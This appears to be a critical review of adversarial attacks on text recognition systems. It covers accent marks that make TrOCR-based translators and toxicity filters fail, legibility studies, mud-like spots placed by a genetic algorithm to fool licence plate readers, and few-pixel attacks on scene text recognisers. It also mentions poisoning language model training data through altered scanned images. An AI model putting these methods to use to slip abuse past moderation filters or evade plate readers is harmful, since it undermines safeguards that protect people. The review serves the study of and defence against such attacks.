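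### From a wrong letter to a wrong translation

In the second test, TrOCR passed its transcription to Facebook's English-to-French translator. The translator receives only this text, so its input doesn't show when TrOCR has misread a word.

The harm a recognition error does depends on the word. *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* gives an example from an attack that altered pixels instead of adding accents. TrOCR correctly read a handwritten sentence as "A robot may not injure a human being". After the alteration, it read "A robot may now injure a human being". The edit distance is only 1, but the meaning is reversed and the sentence is still correct English. A good translator would translate it faithfully, and someone who saw only the translation would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

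*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) had already described this danger for software that sorts or summarises scanned documents. Such software is highly sensitive to certain words, so a tiny change to the image can greatly change the result. The paper adds that many language models are trained on documents transcribed by OCR software. An attacker could therefore put false text into a model's training data by adding altered images to those documents.

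A small misreading can also lower the chrF score disproportionately. Suppose an accent makes TrOCR read "The train to Oxford leaves at nine today" as "The brain to Oxford leaves at nine today". The French word for "train" is also "train", but the translator now writes "cerveau". "Train" contains four of the two-letter runs that chrF compares: "tr", "ra", "ai" and "in". The English misreading "brain" keeps three of them, but "cerveau" has none, so one wrong letter in the transcription makes a whole word wrong in the translation.

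TrOCR may also produce a non-word, such as "tiain", which the translator's tokeniser then breaks into fragments. The translator may copy the fragments into the French, replace them with a plausible word or mistranslate the rest of the sentence.

Accents can hurt translation even when TrOCR reads them correctly. If it transcribes "tráin", the tokeniser may break up the word just as it breaks up a misspelling. The fall in chrF from 60.9 to 24.2 therefore includes damage from both misread letters and correctly transcribed accents. Deleting accents from the transcription before translating it would easily prevent the second kind of damage.

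The fall of almost 37 points in chrF is too large to be mere paraphrase, but the team reported the same score that the search had minimised. Such a search finds whatever lowers the score, whether or not it would mislead a reader. A second measure that played no part in the search would help. For instance, bilingual readers could judge how many translations were wrong in a way that mattered, and how many were too garbled for anyone to rely on.

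The experiment also didn't test the same translator without TrOCR. It shows that OCR doesn't protect the translator from accents, but not whether OCR reduces or increases the damage. Conventional translators handle added marks very badly, as Salesky and colleagues' text model did with Arabic vowel marks. A developer who removes the OCR step because of this result could therefore make the damage worse.

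OCR errors can spoil translations even without an attacker. *Benchmarking Visually-Situated Translation of Text in Natural Images* classifies common OCR errors and describes how each type affects the translation. It also tests a multimodal model that translates directly from the image. The model could sometimes use the rest of the picture to choose between possible translations, but not consistently.

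### Translating without a transcription

The rendered-text translator built by Salesky and colleagues also has no transcription step. This might help, because the model doesn't have to identify each letter before translating. If an accent made a letter ambiguous in the image, the letter could stay ambiguous inside the model until the rest of the sentence made the word clear.

In the accent test, however, the translator did about as badly as the system with TrOCR. Its chrF fell from 57.9 to 24.5, a loss of 33.4 points compared with that system's 36.7. The two tests used different languages and sentences, so the small gap means little. But the similar losses suggest that the damage doesn't depend on a separate OCR stage that passes on wrong letters.

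It is harder to tell how accents cause errors in this translator than in TrOCR. An accent changes every image slice that includes the marked letter, and so changes the vectors the model computes from those slices. A developer can find the misread word in TrOCR's transcription, but this translator produces no transcription, so a bad translation could come from a misread letter or from later processing.

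The result seems to conflict with Salesky and colleagues' finding that Arabic vowel marks lowered their visual model's score by only 6.4 BLEU points. BLEU and chrF are different scales, but the contrast is still large given that Boucher and colleagues added only five marks to each German passage. The most obvious explanation is that Boucher and colleagues used a search to find marks that did harm, while the Arabic marks were not chosen that way.

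The kind of mark may matter as well. Arabic vowel marks are part of ordinary Arabic writing, though most texts leave them out. Most of the 73 marks in the accent attack never appear in German, so the translator had probably never processed anything like them. A trial with randomly placed marks from the same list would help separate the effect of the search from the effect of the marks, but the paper doesn't include one.

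Another problem is that some accents change the meaning of German words. The list of marks includes the two dots of the umlaut (U+0308), which turn "schon" ("already") into "schön" ("beautiful"). A translator that writes "beautiful" has read the altered text correctly, as a German reader would, so this is not an adversarial example by the usual definition. The umlaut is only one of the 73 marks and makes a new word only in certain places, so it probably accounts for a small part of the fall. But the search favours whatever changes the translation most, and a mark that changes the meaning of the source is very effective at that.

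### Insults that pass and harmless comments that don't

The toxicity test best shows what the attack could do in practice, because each comment has a right and a wrong label. With 500 comments, 87.6% accuracy means 438 correct labels and 31.8% means 159. If the team used the same comments at both budgets and no wrong label became right, the accents reversed 279 of the 438 correct labels, an attack success rate of about 64%.

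Two marks were enough to push accuracy below 50%, the level expected from a coin toss. Garbled text alone would tend to reduce a classifier to guessing, at least if the comments were evenly split between toxic and harmless. For accuracy to fall much further, the classifier has to choose the wrong label systematically, and the search selects for such errors.

The program needs no information about which words matter. Suppose a comment is toxic only because of the word "idiot". Accents on other words hardly change the classifier's score, so the program discards those candidates. An accent that makes TrOCR misread "idiot" lowers the score sharply, so the program keeps it. Most short comments probably contain only one or two such words, which would explain why two accents do so much damage.

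With added accents, the system made errors in both directions. It labelled "Your house is ugly, too" as harmless, and "I'll reply on your talk page" and "Pic of the day Wednesday" as toxic. The paper doesn't include TrOCR's transcriptions of these comments, so the reason for the false alarms is unclear. TrOCR may have turned an ordinary word into a rude one, or the classifier may have learned to treat garbled words as a sign of abuse, since people often disguise insults with odd spellings.

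An attacker gains when the filter labels an insult harmless, but few people want it to block their own harmless comments. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally, so the share of insults that got through, which the operator of a comment section would most want to know, could be higher or lower than 64%.

The attack failed on some insults. The system with TrOCR still labelled "You are a coward and a fool" toxic after accents were added, although *Bad Characters* had got that sentence past the same classifier by adding letters and backspaces.

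Over the whole test, though, the protection was weak. Accents cut accuracy by 64% with TrOCR in front of the classifier, compared with up to 75% for the earlier attack without OCR. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it suggests that an attacker facing the OCR defence can switch from hidden characters to accents and keep most of the effect, although the accents are visible in the text.

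### A model that works from character codes

The fifth system, CANINE, converts each code point of the text into a vector instead of using pictures. It has no vocabulary of word pieces, which should make it more tolerant of odd characters than a conventional language model.

With five marks, however, CANINE's F1 score for question answering fell from 67.6 to 5.0. CANINE takes code points as input, not images, so accents can also harm models that don't use rendered text. Its input gains up to five extra code points, which may rarely or never have followed those letters in its training.

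The figure of 5.0 may exaggerate how often the model was wrong. Each SQuAD question comes with a passage, and the model answers by copying a stretch of it. The paper doesn't specify whether the search added marks to the question or to the passage. If it added them to the passage, a single accent could reduce the score to zero even when the model found the right answer. For example, if the correct answer is "Denver" and the passage now contains "Deńver", the model copies the accent too. F1 compares whole words, so it counts "Deńver" as a different word.

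A search that minimises F1 would soon find this shortcut. If the marks went only into the question, the answer in the passage would be unchanged, and nearly all of the fall would come from answers that were really wrong. The two cases imply very different things about CANINE, so its result, the largest fall of the five, is also the hardest to interpret.

### Published models on the team's own machines

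The team ran all the models from Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Google on its own computers and attacked no online service. The paper's abstract refers to real-world attacks against production models, but "production models" here means models that anyone can download. IBM's *MAX Toxic Comment Classifier* page, for example, gives a one-line command for downloading the classifier and running it locally.

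Some of the models are also less closely tied to the named companies than others. Microsoft published TrOCR, and IBM published the toxicity classifier. Google designed CANINE, but the team attacked a question-answering version that another developer had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The rendered-text translator is Salesky and colleagues' modification of Facebook's translation software.

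Unlike these local copies, an online service might clean up the text before processing it, limit queries or combine several models, any of which could affect the attack. The search could in principle run against such a service, but the five results don't show how well it would work there.

The tests also cover only one version of the OCR defence. *Bad Characters* tuned its recogniser to the font, but *When Vision Fails* doesn't mention tuning TrOCR to Arial Unicode MS. A recogniser trained on thousands of accented words in the right font might do better, or a new search might fool it just as easily. These figures can't settle which.

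How the text is drawn also affects the transcription. TrOCR takes an image of fixed size, so the program must cut a long sentence into pieces, draw each piece separately and join the transcriptions. Boucher and colleagues illustrate the problems this can cause with the words "uncharted backwaters of the". A cut through a letter leads to misreadings. A cut between two letters of "backwaters" is less harmful, but the model can no longer use one half of the word to help recognise the other. Extra white space at the edge of an image can also add a false space to the transcription.

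They recommend that anyone who publishes a visual text model also specify exactly how to render and divide the text, because these details affect performance much as the model's own settings do. The attack depends on these details too. A larger font could make a small dot easier to distinguish from part of a letter, and another typeface could put the accents in slightly different places. The tests used only one font, so we can't tell how much of the damage would carry over to other fonts.

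The models are old by the standards of this field. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues) notes that OCR has improved quickly with vision-language models, although most of the models it tested work well on fewer than ten scripts. Newer recognisers might read a stray tilde correctly, or they might fail on other marks. Finding out would require running the search again on a current model, because the original search selected accents that fooled TrOCR.

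## Can people still read what the machines misread?

The errors that accents cause in recognisers are evidence of a flaw only if people can still read the accented text. Boucher and colleagues tested this in a user study, and nearly all participants read the sentences correctly. But the study used few sentences and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much harder the accents made the text to read.

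### Why legibility is part of the definition

An adversarial example must remain readable to a person, so printing a black rectangle over the text doesn't count, even though it would make any recogniser fail. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* therefore describes its attack as making changes that leave the meaning the same for a human reader.

The invisible characters in *Bad Characters* left the text looking the same as the original, so people could still read it. Accents are visible, so someone has to check that the text is still legible. Attacks on photographs usually limit how much each pixel may change. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* that there is no such agreed limit for text. Many attacks assume that text stays legible if only one or two characters change.

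The five-mark budget in *When Vision Fails* is the same kind of limit. It stays at five whether the marks are spread over a long sentence or crowded into one short word.

### The user study

Boucher and colleagues recruited 200 people with at least a US high school education through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The advertisement described a survey about reading short sentences and didn't mention accents. Participants earned $1.50 and took just under three minutes on average. The team discarded six identical low-quality responses, which left 194.

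Participants first used only standard English characters to retype five harmless sentences with added accents, including "It annoys me that Fido barks" and "An evil thought struck Dave". The paper reports accuracy for only three of the sentences, without explaining why. Accuracy on those three ranged from 93.3% to 97.9%, so between 4 and 13 of the 194 people got each one wrong. The team ignored minor differences in punctuation and capital letters. In most errors, people typed a similar word, such as "tube" for "tub" or "John laid" for "John lay".

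In the second task, participants saw twelve accented sentences and ticked the toxic ones. The instructions defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Six of the sentences were toxic. The team had also chosen the sentences so that the classifier behind TrOCR got six right and six wrong. The table shows the share of people who gave the correct label for each sentence:

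| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic sentences | 93.8%, 94.8%, 96.4% | 80.4%, 93.3%, 97.9% |
| Harmless sentences | 99.0%, 99.0%, 99.0% | 98.5%, 99.0%, 99.5% |

People averaged 97.0% on the sentences that the classifier got wrong and 94.8% on those it got right. The sentences that fooled the classifier were therefore no harder for people than the others.

### Problems with the study

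The scores for harmless sentences are weaker evidence of readability than they look. The correct response was to leave these sentences unticked, so anyone who skipped one because they couldn't read it was still marked correct. The toxic sentences are a better test because participants had to tick them. At least 93.8% of participants ticked each of the three toxic sentences that got past the classifier.

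Even then, a participant could succeed by recognising a single word, such as "idiot". Recognising one word is enough to show that an insult still works with accents added, but translation requires the reader to understand the whole sentence. The retyping task tests this better, though it covers fewer sentences.

No group of participants saw the sentences without accents, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with accents. The lowest score, 80.4%, was for "this band sucks anyways". The 38 people who didn't tick it may have read it correctly but found it too mild to be toxic. Those who typed "John laid the ball in the box" may have been correcting the grammar. "Tube" for "tub" looks more like a misreading, since "The tub leaked water" needs no correction.

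Boucher and colleagues conclude that accents don't affect human accuracy. Accuracy was high with accents, but the results don't show whether it would have been higher without them.

The choice of sentences is another problem, and recruiting more people wouldn't have helped with it. The team picked short sentences by hand and, for the toxic examples, looked for comparatively mild language. The attack may have produced other sentences that are much harder to read, so a random sample would have been better.

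The short sentences may have made the test harder. "The tub leaked water." has 21 characters, so five marks would affect about a quarter of them. In a long news sentence, the same five marks could leave most words untouched, and the reader would have more context for guessing the rest.

The study also didn't compare reading times, and added accents slow people down. Labusch, Perea and Hyönä (2025), in *The Costs of Adding versus Omitting Diacritics in Visual Word Recognition*, asked 76 German speakers to decide whether each word named an animal. Adding an umlaut, as in "Schwän" for "Schwan" (swan), delayed answers by 27 milliseconds for animal names and 39 for other words. Accuracy stayed high. Earlier experiments found delays of about 19 milliseconds in French and 6 to 7 in Spanish.

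These delays are tiny, but each word had only one added mark, of a kind German readers see every day. Several unfamiliar marks on one word could slow people down more. *A Context-Contrastive Inference* (2024) notes that even skilled readers of Arabic, who know its vowel marks well, tend to read heavily marked text more slowly.

Reading speed matters for a moderator who skims hundreds of comments. In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found that images altered to fool several vision models could also mislead people who saw them only briefly. Their images showed objects rather than text, but people might also misread accented text at a glance, even if they could read it with more time.

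Still, the main conclusion is probably right. The classifier was correct on only 31.8% of 500 accented comments, while people scored at least 80% on each of the twelve sentences they saw. The other comments would have to be far harder to read for people to do as badly as the classifier.

### Predicting what people can read

Asking each of 194 people about 500 adversarial examples would take 97,000 judgements, so researchers need a test that requires less human effort. Seth and colleagues used human judgements to train a model that predicts legibility.

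Researchers started with 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters. For each word, a program picked a random share of the letters and replaced them with similar-looking characters from about 12,000 in Unicode. Annotators saw two altered versions of the same word, but not the original. They chose the more legible version, or answered that both were equally legible or that neither was legible. In later rounds, the program made the two versions more alike to get finer comparisons.

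Seth and colleagues collected 30,320 annotations and called the dataset LEGIT. For the test set, three people judged each pair. All three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs and two agreed on another 43.6%. The team dropped the rest. They kept 150 annotators and excluded 686 who failed a first quality check, many of them apparently spammers. Boucher and colleagues used the same website but discarded only six responses, so some of their participants' errors may have come from carelessness.

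The best model uses TrOCR's encoder, followed by a small network that outputs a score, s. Its input is a picture of the altered word next to the original. A score above zero means that the model predicts the altered word is legible. Training fits two probabilities to the annotators' answers:

P(a word is legible) = σ(s)

P(version 1 is more legible than version 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The table compares this model with simpler methods:

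| Method | Legible or not (F1) | More legible of two (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | 0.677 | 50.0% |
| Use only how many letters changed and how close the substitutes were | 0.665 | 74.4% |
| Compare the pixels of each letter | 0.845 | 79.0% |
| Trained TrOCR model | 0.905 | 85.8% |
| Trained TrOCR model, hard cases only | 0.726 | 75.7% |

Knowing how many letters changed and how close each substitute was didn't help to tell legible words from illegible ones (second row), so a perturbation budget based on these measures may not keep words readable. The trained model did much better, and its F1 score rose to 0.960 on words where all three annotators agreed. It was less reliable on heavily altered words, which are the ones an attacker would most need to check.

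The model can't yet predict whether people can read text altered by the accent attack. Seth and colleagues only replaced letters, so their data includes ready-made accented letters such as "é" but not marks added to intact letters. The annotators also saw words on their own. Context often helps people work out a damaged word, so the model probably underestimates how legible a word is in a sentence. To fix both problems, someone would have to collect judgements of accented sentences and retrain the model on them.

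### Adding legibility to the search

When a search optimises only for fooling the model, nothing keeps the text readable. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this for attacks that replace words. As its example search got closer to fooling the classifier, the number of replaced words rose quickly and the text drifted from its original meaning.

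HydraText, an evolutionary attack, searches for edits that fool the model, change as few words as possible and preserve the meaning. On 44,237 test cases, it succeeded about as often as five recent attacks, and its changes were less noticeable.

The accent search could use a legibility score in a similar way. Suppose L is the lowest score of any word in the sentence, since one unreadable word can spoil the meaning. The simplest approach subtracts a multiple of L from the fitness:

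fitness = −(edit distance) − λ × L

The search minimises this number, so it favours candidates that are both damaging and legible. The weight λ sets how much legibility counts. Take three imaginary candidates:

| Candidate | Edit distance | L | Fitness with λ = 1 | Fitness with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −1 | −11 | −10 |
| B | 9 | 2 | −11 | −13 |
| C | 7 | 1 | −8 | −9 |

With λ = 1, A and B tie, although the model predicts that people can't read one of the words in A. With λ = 2, B wins, so the result depends on λ, a weight that the attacker has to guess.

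A multi-objective search keeps every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on both measures (the Pareto-optimal candidates), so the attacker doesn't have to choose a weight at the start. Here the search would keep A and B and drop C, because B is both more damaging and more legible than C. The attacker could then choose B, the most damaging candidate with a positive L. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) works in much the same way, with simple rules for the final choice.

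Adding legibility to the search needn't require extra queries, because the attacker can run the scoring model locally. When the attacker sees only the output string, many candidates have the same edit distance, and the search could break these ties in favour of the more legible candidate.

The attack might still do a lot of damage when restricted to legible substitutions. Seth and colleagues used their model to filter out illegible substitutions and applied the rest to 2,000 online comments. These harmed a toxicity classifier's performance more than substitutions from VIPER, an earlier attack without this filter.

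However, a search that rewards high legibility scores will also find text that the scoring model wrongly rates as legible. The model's accuracy on LEGIT wouldn't carry over to these examples, because the search would have selected them partly for the model's mistakes. The best model is also built from TrOCR, which accents are known to fool, although here the model is given the original word for comparison. People would still need to check a sample of the final sentences.

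People can also take part in the search. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, had a program generate altered images that fooled a classifier, then asked a participant to pick the ones closest to the original. The program made new candidates from those. The search can use these choices because it needs only a ranking, not a score. About ten rounds of questions were enough to find a misclassified image. For text, participants could pick the version that is easiest to read.

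Bradley and Blossom (2023), in *The Generation of Visually Credible Adversarial Examples with Genetic Algorithms*, aimed for adversarial examples that look credible. For text, this is stricter than requiring legibility, because a word like "tráin" is easy to read but looks odd in an English sentence.

### Text meant for people and not for machines

Some designers want text that people can read and software can't. Nguyen, Tran and Huynh (2026), in *Legibility vs. Extractability*, looked for ways to stop students from copying exam questions into AI tools by taking screenshots. They designed the changes by hand instead of searching for them, and tested four chatbots that can read images. Participants rated how easy the text was to read, from 1 (very difficult) to 5 (very easy). The percentages are the approximate shares of characters that each chatbot read correctly:

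| Text | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Claude | Gemini | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Arial | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Mildly distorted font | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Moderately distorted font | 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| Heavily distorted font | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 2 |
| Changing colours | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| Moving lines | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 3 |
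| Blur except near the cursor | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4 |

The fonts that stopped more models were also harder for people to read. The two milder ones stopped only ChatGPT, yet they cut the human rating from 5 to 3. The heavily distorted font also stopped DeepSeek and Claude, but people found it difficult to read, while Gemini still read about 90% of it.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend the last method, which blurs everything except a small area around the mouse cursor. It stopped all four chatbots, and people rated it easy to read. But people could move the cursor to reveal each part of the text, while the chatbots got one screenshot with most of the text blurred. A person with only that screenshot couldn't read most of it either, so the blur doesn't create an adversarial example. It may discourage copying, but a student could get around it by taking several screenshots.

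The figures are also rough. The paper doesn't give the number of participants. Participants transcribed the text, but the paper reports only their ratings. Its prose and table are also inconsistent in places. For example, the prose puts all four chatbots at about 90% with moving lines, while the table gives ChatGPT about 0%.

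## What happens when the search changes the picture instead of the text?

In the accent attack, the program that Boucher and colleagues used returns an altered string, and the picture changes only because software draws that string. A developer can check the string before the software draws it and delete any unusual marks. When the attacker changes a photograph, or the object in front of the camera, the developer has no string to check, because character codes first appear in the recogniser's output, as ordinary letters and digits.

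Evolutionary searches have made licence plate and scene text recognisers misread more than 90% of test images by adding one small spot or changing four to seven pixels. But these rates come from tests on image files, and a single wrong character counted as a success. A newer attack tries to make the recogniser misread every character.

### A spot of mud on a licence plate

A licence plate reader finds the plate in a photograph, cuts it into characters and classifies each character with a neural network. Some drivers leave mud on their plates, hoping to avoid fines. Randomly placed mud seldom fools the software, but Qian, Ma and colleagues (2019) asked in *Spot Evasion Attacks* whether a carefully placed spot would. They point out that the police would find such a spot hard to deal with because it could be an accident.

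The attacker decides on the spot's size, shape and brightness beforehand and searches only for its position. The one-pixel attack, by contrast, also searches for a colour. For a square spot r pixels wide with one corner at (a, b), the problem is to find the a and b that maximise

f(X ⊙ (J − M) + δM)

Here X is the image of the character, M is a grid of the same size with ones where the spot lies and zeros elsewhere, and J is a grid of ones. ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the first term sets the pixels under the spot to zero and the second gives them the value δ. f is the network's confidence in the letter the attacker wants it to read, such as B when the plate has a D.

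The team tried values of δ from −255 to 255. Taken literally, the formula would put negative values into the image, and pixels can't be negative, so the program probably adds δ to the existing pixels and limits the result to the range from black to white. The results fit this reading, since spots of −50 and +50, which would both be faint, did little damage.

### How the genetic algorithm moves the spot

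The search is a classical genetic algorithm that maximises its fitness, the confidence f. Each candidate is a position written as a binary string. The program starts with ten random positions and runs for up to 100 generations.

In each generation, the program picks parents by roulette-wheel selection, so each candidate's chance is proportional to its fitness. A position that gives the wanted letter a confidence of 40% is four times as likely to become a parent as one that gives it 10%. With probability 0.8, the program swaps everything after a random point in the two parents' strings. With probability 0.01, it also mutates them.

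Because crossover swaps binary digits, it often works more like a random jump than a small adjustment to the spot's position. Suppose two parents have the neighbouring horizontal positions 7 and 8, which are 00111 and 01000 in binary. If they swap everything after the second digit, the children are 00000 and 01111, or 0 and 15.

The children then replace the whole population, so the program can lose the best position it has found, which can't happen in differential evolution. The program returns the best position in the last generation, even if an earlier one was better.

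The printed listing also has an error. Its loop continues while the confidence is below 0.99 or fewer than 100 generations have passed, so a search that never reached 0.99 would never end. The condition should use "and" so that the search stops at whichever limit it reaches first.

### Bigger and brighter spots work better

Qian and colleagues tested 60 images of single characters, ten for each letter from A to F. The network read all 60 correctly before the attack. The table shows the share it misread with a spot added, including images it read as a different wrong letter from the one the attacker wanted.

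| Spot | Share of the image covered | δ = −255 | δ = −100 | δ = −50 | δ = +50 | δ = +100 | δ = +255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 7 × 7 | 2.33% | 75.0% | 48.3% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 75.0% | 93.3% |
| Circle | 2.00% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Ellipse | 1.48% | 58.3% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Square, 5 × 5 | 1.19% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 11.7% | 23.3% | 51.7% | 83.3% |

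The highest rate was 93.3%, or 56 of the 60 images. A 3 × 3 pixel square never reached 70% at any brightness. Shape seems to matter much less than size, so an attacker could search with a square, as the team suggests, and then round it off to look more natural.

Bright spots did more damage than dark ones. Qian and colleagues cite an earlier explanation that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to choose any particular letter. The plate's colours may also contribute. Ordinary Chinese car plates have white characters on a blue background, so a bright spot can look like an extra piece of a letter, while a dark one can only make a gap. Real mud is usually dark, and the best result for a dark spot was 75%.

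### Trying every position costs about the same

A 7 × 7 square can take only 1,566 positions on a 35 × 60 pixel image, 29 in one direction times 54 in the other. A genetic algorithm that tests ten candidates in each of 100 generations makes about 1,000 queries. With roughly 50% more queries, the attacker could try every position and be certain of finding the best one.

Trying every position may even be cheaper. The network returns its confidence in all the letters at once, so the same 1,566 queries show the best position for every target. The genetic algorithm needs a separate run for each:

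| Method | Queries for one target letter | Queries for five target letters |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | About 1,000 | About 5,000 |
| Every position | 1,566 | 1,566 |

The method compares targets, and some changes are much easier than others. With a 3 × 3 spot at +200, for example, the search turned nine of the ten Cs into an E but only two into an A. The attacker would therefore want to try several letters and use the easiest.

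The genetic algorithm probably also tests far fewer than 1,000 different positions. Each generation has five pairs of parents, so a full run has 500 pairs, and with a mutation probability of 0.01 only about five of them mutate. Without a mutation, the program can only rearrange the digits of the ten positions it drew at the start. After some generations, most candidates are likely to be copies of one another, and querying a copy adds no new information. A program that drew 1,000 different positions at random would cover 64% of all possible positions.

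The success rates may therefore understate what a single spot can do. On four images, the search found no position where the brightest 7 × 7 square worked, but it could have missed one. An evolutionary search would make more sense with several spots, because even two squares can be arranged in about 1.2 million ways.

### Which network did the spots fool?

*Spot Evasion Attacks* reports in its abstract a success rate of over 93% against HyperLPR, a number plate reader used in car parks and traffic systems. The search runs on a substitute network that the team trained, so it doesn't query HyperLPR. The attacker uses the substitute to find a position for the spot, then puts the spot on a real plate and relies on HyperLPR making the same mistake.

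The rates in the table appear to be for attacks on the substitute. Qian and colleagues trained it on 2,300 character images, and it reached 98.38% accuracy. They took the 60 test images from that training set and kept only ones that the network classified correctly. They report no separate success rate for spots found on the substitute and then tried on HyperLPR. Spots that fool one network often fool a similar one, but the rate against HyperLPR could be much lower than 93%.

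The substitute's task may also have been easier than a real plate reader's. The training set has about 380 images of the letters A to F. If that means 380 of each, these six letters make up almost the whole set. A real reader has to distinguish 26 letters, ten digits and the Chinese characters for the provinces. With more possible answers, a spot might be more likely to cause a misreading but less likely to cause a specific one.

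The 60 images came from the training set. Networks tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so these could have been harder to attack than new photographs. Either way, 60 images of six letters are limited evidence about plate readers in general.

The paper is also about a physical attack, but reports no success rate for a spot on a real plate. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) classes its attack among the digital ones, which assume that the attacker can alter the image after the camera has taken it, something a driver can't do. On the road, the light, distance and camera angle change how a spot looks. The plate reader also crops the characters itself, and a slightly different crop would move the spot within the image.

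### Where one letter turns into another

For a given pair of letters, the successful spots tended to fall in the same area of the character across images. Qian and colleagues noticed that this area was often related to the shape of the target letter. To turn a D into a B, for instance, the search put the spot in the middle of the D. The two letters differ mainly there, since a B has strokes that meet in the middle and a D is open, so a bright spot supplies part of the missing strokes.

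The same idea explains why most of the spots that turned an F into an E were in the lower part of the letter, since an F needs only a bar at the bottom to become an E. But it doesn't explain the opposite change. Nearly all the spots that turned an E into an F were in the upper half, although the bar an E would have to lose is at the bottom. A small spot can hardly erase a whole bar, so the search may have found some other weakness that has little to do with the shapes of the letters.

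Because the weak areas were consistent, the team could reuse them. For each pair of letters, they overlaid the successful spots and kept the places where more than three overlapped. This produced 22 patterns, or spot clusters. Adding each pattern to ten images fooled the network in 139 of 220 cases (63.2%), without a new search for each image. However, the patterns seem to come from the same 60 images used in the test, so they could be less successful on new photographs of the same letters.

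If a spot makes a D look more like a B, a person might hesitate too, and the network's answer is less of a mistake. The umlaut in the accent attack raised a similar problem, because it can turn one German word into another. Qian and colleagues write that people would hardly notice the spots, but a 7 × 7 square is a fifth as wide as the image of the character, so people would probably see it. They might still read the letter correctly, especially at full size, but the paper doesn't report a reading test.

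### Changing a few pixels in a photographed word

The licence plate network classified one character at a time, but scene text recognisers usually take a picture of a whole word and output a string. Xu, Dai and Cao (2021), in *Less Is Better*, attacked such models by changing very few pixels, using the probabilities the models gave to their possible outputs. *The Best Protection is Attack* (2023) develops the method further and describes it as needing only the model's output.

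Both attacks use differential evolution to choose the positions and values of the altered pixels. The later version is called Adaptive-Discrete Differential Evolution, or AD²E. "Discrete" means the search picks from separate values instead of a continuous range. Ordinary differential evolution can waste queries on candidates that differ only in their decimals, because positions 12.1 and 12.4 both round to pixel 12.

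Using fewer colours would save even more. A colour pixel usually has 256 levels each of red, green and blue, which gives about 16.8 million possible colours. A search that used only the lowest and highest level of each would have eight to choose from. *The Best Protection is Attack* reports that its narrower search greatly reduced the number of queries.

The "adaptive" part concerns when new candidates join the population. *A review of adversarial examples for optical character recognition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes AD²E as a combination of two kinds of differential evolution. The standard kind builds a whole generation of trials from the old population, then updates all the members together. The program can therefore run the trials through the model in one batch, which is fast on a graphics processor. The dynamic kind updates one member at a time, so a good trial can contribute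 to the next one. This takes fewer generations, but the program has to wait for the model's output on each trial, and the population can get stuck around a mediocre solution.

In each generation, AD²E estimates whether the population already contains a candidate close to success. If so, it updates members one at a time to finish quickly. If not, it updates them in batches. If the search seems stuck, it ends that attempt to save time.

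### Four to seven pixels were enough

Guo and colleagues compare the two attacks with an earlier one that had full access to the model. They ran all three against the same four scene text recognisers, which date from 2019 or earlier. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across four standard sets of word images, two with mostly straight text and two with curved or slanted text.

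| Recogniser | Full access (2020) | *Less Is Better* | *The Best Protection is Attack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 99.5–100% | 98.0–99.5% | 99.7–100% |
| Rosetta | 99.7–100% | 98.8–100% | 99.7–100% |
| STAR-Net | 96.2–100% | 96.7–98.5% | 98.1–99.5% |
| TRBA | 93.5–99.6% | 94.7–97.2% | 97.2–100% |
| Pixels changed | Over 1,000 | 4–7 | 4–7 |

The two black-box attacks changed very few pixels and did about as well as the 2020 attack, which had full access. Their changes weren't necessarily smaller overall, because they limit only the number of pixels, and each pixel can go from black to white. The 2020 attack spread its changes over much of the image but tried to keep their total size down. Seven bright dots on a dark sign could be easier to see than a faint change to a thousand pixels.

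The success rate rose by at most about three percentage points from 2021 to 2023, because the first attack already succeeded nearly every time. If the later method is an advance, it is mainly because it needs fewer queries. That matters most against an online service. *The Best Protection is Attack* includes a test against one, the OCR engine of the Chinese company Baidu, and reports a much higher success rate there than existing attacks achieved.

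*Less Is Better* partly attributes the attack's success with so few pixels to recurrent neural networks. These process a word from one end to the other and carry forward a summary of what came before, so a change near one letter can affect how the model reads others. Recurrence can't be the whole explanation, however, because the attack also succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on Rosetta, which has no recurrent network.

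A simpler reason is that success was easy to achieve. Guo and colleagues list the 2023 attack as untargeted, which means any change to the output counts as a success. A recogniser that reads "food" as "foud" has failed by this standard, and a long word gives the search many letters to choose from. The success rates therefore measure how often the search can cause an error somewhere in a word, but not how much of the word the recogniser still reads correctly.

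Guo and colleagues also note that the attack has image size requirements. A recogniser usually resizes a word to fixed dimensions before reading it. If the attacker changes single pixels in a large photograph, shrinking the photograph may blend them into their neighbours, which could remove the effect.

### Hiding text by attacking the recogniser

*The Best Protection is Attack* treats the method as a way to protect privacy. People post photographs that contain addresses, name badges or phone numbers, and anyone can run a scene text recogniser over thousands of them. Blacking out the text works but spoils the picture. Changing a few pixels might stop the software from reading the text while leaving it readable to friends.

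The person posting the photograph can change any pixel in the file before uploading it, so an attack that works on files but not on physical objects is enough for this purpose. The driver in the licence plate study has no such control over the traffic camera's files.

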